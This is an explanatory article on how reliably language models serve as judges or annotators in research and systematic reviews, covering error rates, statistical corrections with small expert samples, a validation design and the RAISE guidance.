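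The strongest models led to the wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about 50%, compared with 53% for random labels. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o, one of the best models, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%.

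Someone who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant one. Real differences could be hidden in 98% of cases and reversed in 68%. These rates are high partly because there were at least 90 combinations to choose from. But even with only the seven best models, it was possible to produce a false difference for 70% of hypotheses and hide a real one for 68%. A reader who sees only the chosen combination can't tell whether it was picked for its result, so Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting every one tried.

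Higher accuracy reduced the risk but did not remove it. In one task, a combination with an F1 of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The statistical analysis explained only 15% of the variation in risk, and prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained part. Results close to the threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable.

The 31% probably overstates the risk for the best current models, since the models tested date from 2024 and 2025. Baumann and colleagues removed items on which the annotators disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as correct, but a second group of human annotators would also have changed some borderline conclusions.

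They then tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels to reduce the errors. Mixing human and model labels without correction left false positives at 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels alone lowered them to around 10%, but a sample that small rarely detects any difference, real or not. Random labels also gave few false positives (8%), and missed 93% of the real differences. Statistical corrections brought false positives close to the intended 5%, but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than uncorrected mixing did. Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the best result on average, an overall risk of about 20%. Using human labels to choose the best model for each task lowered the risk by only about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

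### Promising, and below the required standard

Authors often recommend a method while reporting that it isn't reliable enough. Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *PRISMA-LLM*, studied 888 papers about automating systematic reviews, published up to June 2025. Among 118 papers on language models whose overall verdict was purely positive, 52% reported that the method fell short of the reliability or performance needed for its intended use. The share was 67% among 57 papers that were positive with caveats, and 79% among 38 that were mixed or negative.

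This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because a tool can save time when people check its output and still be unfit to work alone, a distinction Zabaleta and Lin make. But someone who reads only that a method is "promising" can't tell whether it is promising as an aid to human reviewers or as a replacement for them. The percentages also depend partly on a model, because Llama 3.3 70B sorted the papers' statements into categories and the research team then reviewed those categories against quotations.

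Since 2023, 38% of papers that used software products and 9% of those that used language models directly have reported no evaluation, though the software companies may have published tests of their products elsewhere.

Zabaleta and Lin propose a 16-item checklist for reporting such work. Authors would describe important alternatives that failed, which would show how many prompts they tried, and report false positives, false negatives and how much of the output people checked. Zabaleta and Lin want stronger validation wherever an error could change a review's included studies or conclusions, even if the tool is technically simple. The checklist isn't an official extension of PRISMA, and nobody has yet tested it with users.

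### When the experts disagree

All these calculations assume that the reference judgements are right, which is more likely if several experts judge the documents independently. The majority judgement then becomes the reference, and how often the experts disagree shows how hard the task is.

Measuring experts and a model against the experts' majority vote favors the experts, because their own votes help decide the majority. Suppose three experts are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no criterion, and their errors are independent. Each will match the majority 84% of the time. A fourth expert who is just as accurate, but whose vote doesn't count, will match it only 74% of the time. A model that scores 74% will therefore seem 10 points worse than the three experts, even though it is as accurate as they are.

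A fairer approach tests whether the model can replace one of the experts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the others about as well as that person does. The model passes if it does so for at least half of the annotators. The test requires the same people to judge every document, which is often impractical.

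Omar and colleagues remove that requirement. Their test needs at least three human judgements per item, from any experts. It draws a random sample of items and three human judgements for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement, and repeats the process many times. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If the experts' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may drop to 0.56 with the model included. The model passes if disagreement stays within the limit in at least 95% of the repeats.

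About 100 items were often enough. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt and in 95 when each model used its best of five prompts. Some of that increase is probably luck.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the experts' alpha is at least 0.2, since otherwise there is little shared judgement for the model to match. Reviewers who haven't agreed on how to apply RoB 2 might not reach that level. The test replaces one judgement in three, so passing it is better evidence for adding a model to a panel than for letting it work alone. A model will also do well if it repeats a mistake the experts share. Baumann and colleagues found that models that passed the earlier version of the test could still lead to wrong conclusions.

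### Correcting a total with a small expert sample

Sometimes the aim is to estimate a total, such as the share of companies that meet a criterion. Prediction-powered inference combines many model judgements with a few expert ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic formula:

corrected share = model's share − average of (model's judgement − expert's judgement)

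Here "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, and the average covers only the documents the expert has judged. Suppose a model judges 900 policies and outputs "met" for 70% of them. The model and an expert then both judge another 100 randomly chosen policies. The model outputs "met" for 72 of these and the expert for 60, so the model's share is 12 points too high. The corrected share is 70 − 12 = 58%.

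*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the correction works because both sets of policies come from the same population, so the model should score both about equally leniently. It fails if the expert chooses the easy policies or if the model's bias differs between the two sets.

The margin of error depends mostly on how often the model and the expert disagree. Suppose that among the 100 policies, the model alone gives "met" to 14 and the expert alone to 2. The corrected share then has a margin of about 8 points, compared with 9.6 for the expert's 100 judgements alone. The model's 900 extra judgements reduce the margin about as much as 42 more expert judgements would. If the two disagreed on only five policies, the corrected share would be about as precise as an estimate from 330 expert judgements. If they disagreed on 30, it would be less precise than an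 estimate from the expert's 100 judgements alone, so newer versions of the method give less weight to a poor model.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that a model is worth using only if the squared correlation between its judgements and human judgements is at least 0.4, and that it is too poor below 0.2. The squared correlation is 0.45 in the example with 16 disagreements. Arawjo's software does not calculate anything from fewer than 15 human labels.

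Arawjo warns against the common practice of checking that a model agrees well with people and then running statistical tests on its raw scores. In simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because even a small bias looks significant when a model has little random error, as in the example of the banks and hospitals. In one case built around a real model, the finding was false even though the researchers had combined several judges, used a separate validation set, had two people rate a sample and found "substantial" agreement.

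The correction doesn't change individual judgements, so a company that the model wrongly failed is still marked as failed, even if the total is now right. The correction also moves the total towards the expert's judgements, including any mistakes in them.

### A validation design

Suppose a regulator wants a model to check 2,000 company policies against 30 criteria, and expects about 15% of the judgements to be "not met". Before running the model, the regulator should write down what the judgements will be used to decide, whether a wrong "met" or a wrong "not met" is worse, and what error rate is acceptable. If nobody will recheck criteria marked "met", the share of unmet criteria that the model catches matters most.

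The regulator then draws 75 policies at random from the 2,000 and uses 15 to develop the prompt and 60 to test it. According to the earlier table, 60 policies give a margin of about 5 points for the share of failures caught if the correlation is 0.1. Two experts judge all 60 independently and a third settles their disagreements. None of them sees the model's output. The first two experts make 3,600 judgements, which takes 120 hours at two minutes each. A regulator that can accept a margin of 10 points needs only 15 test policies and 30 hours.

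The original judgements of the first two experts are worth keeping, because their agreement is the best available baseline.

Once the prompt is finished, the team fixes the model version, the prompt and the retrieval settings, and runs the test once for the main result. It can then repeat the run and try a second model to see how many judgements change. For each criterion, it reports the four counts of right and wrong "met" and "not met" judgements, along with the score from giving the same answer every time. It has to calculate margins of error with the policy, not the single judgement, as the unit. Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals, a common way to calculate these margins, are often unreliable for samples smaller than 100, so a statistician should choose the method.

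If the regulator plans to have people check the model's output, it also needs to test how many of the model's errors they correct. It needs a new random sample of expert judgements from time to time, and a new test when the provider changes the model. It can use the same samples to correct the overall compliance rate.

### What RAISE asks for

The main guidance on using AI in systematic reviews is RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis). According to slides published by the National Academies, its developers began with a survey that drew 164 responses, posted a first version in September 2024 and expanded it to three papers in summer 2025. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Cochrane and three other review organisations apply it.

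Review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review, and they remain responsible for the result. They have to justify the choice of tool for their review, keep human oversight and report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including risk-of-bias ratings. The report should name the tool, its version and the date of use, and describe its validation and limitations. If the existing evidence on the tool doesn't fit the review well, authors may need to pilot it on their material. The position statement also calls on developers to publish their evaluations and describe the data behind them, and suggests considering independent evaluations.

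The statement sensibly compares AI with what reviewers do now. In a rapid review, one person often screens abstracts alone, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. Adding a model as a second screener could reduce that risk, even if the model is too unreliable to screen alone.

The April 2026 version of RAISE seems to be stricter about using AI to judge the quality of studies. According to *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary by the review software company Nested Knowledge, RAISE treats AI as a supplement to human appraisal that authors should validate within each review. The company stresses that this is its own interpretation. Nested Knowledge's advice for its own tool looks more relaxed, since it lets experts either check every output or show that the tool is adequate.

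The position statement doesn't specify how accurate a tool has to be. Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, calls this an area of uncertainty and presents a survey meant to inform future benchmarks. For now, review teams have to set their own threshold. The position statement asks them to describe and justify their use of AI in the review's protocol, so they can fix the threshold there before they see the results.
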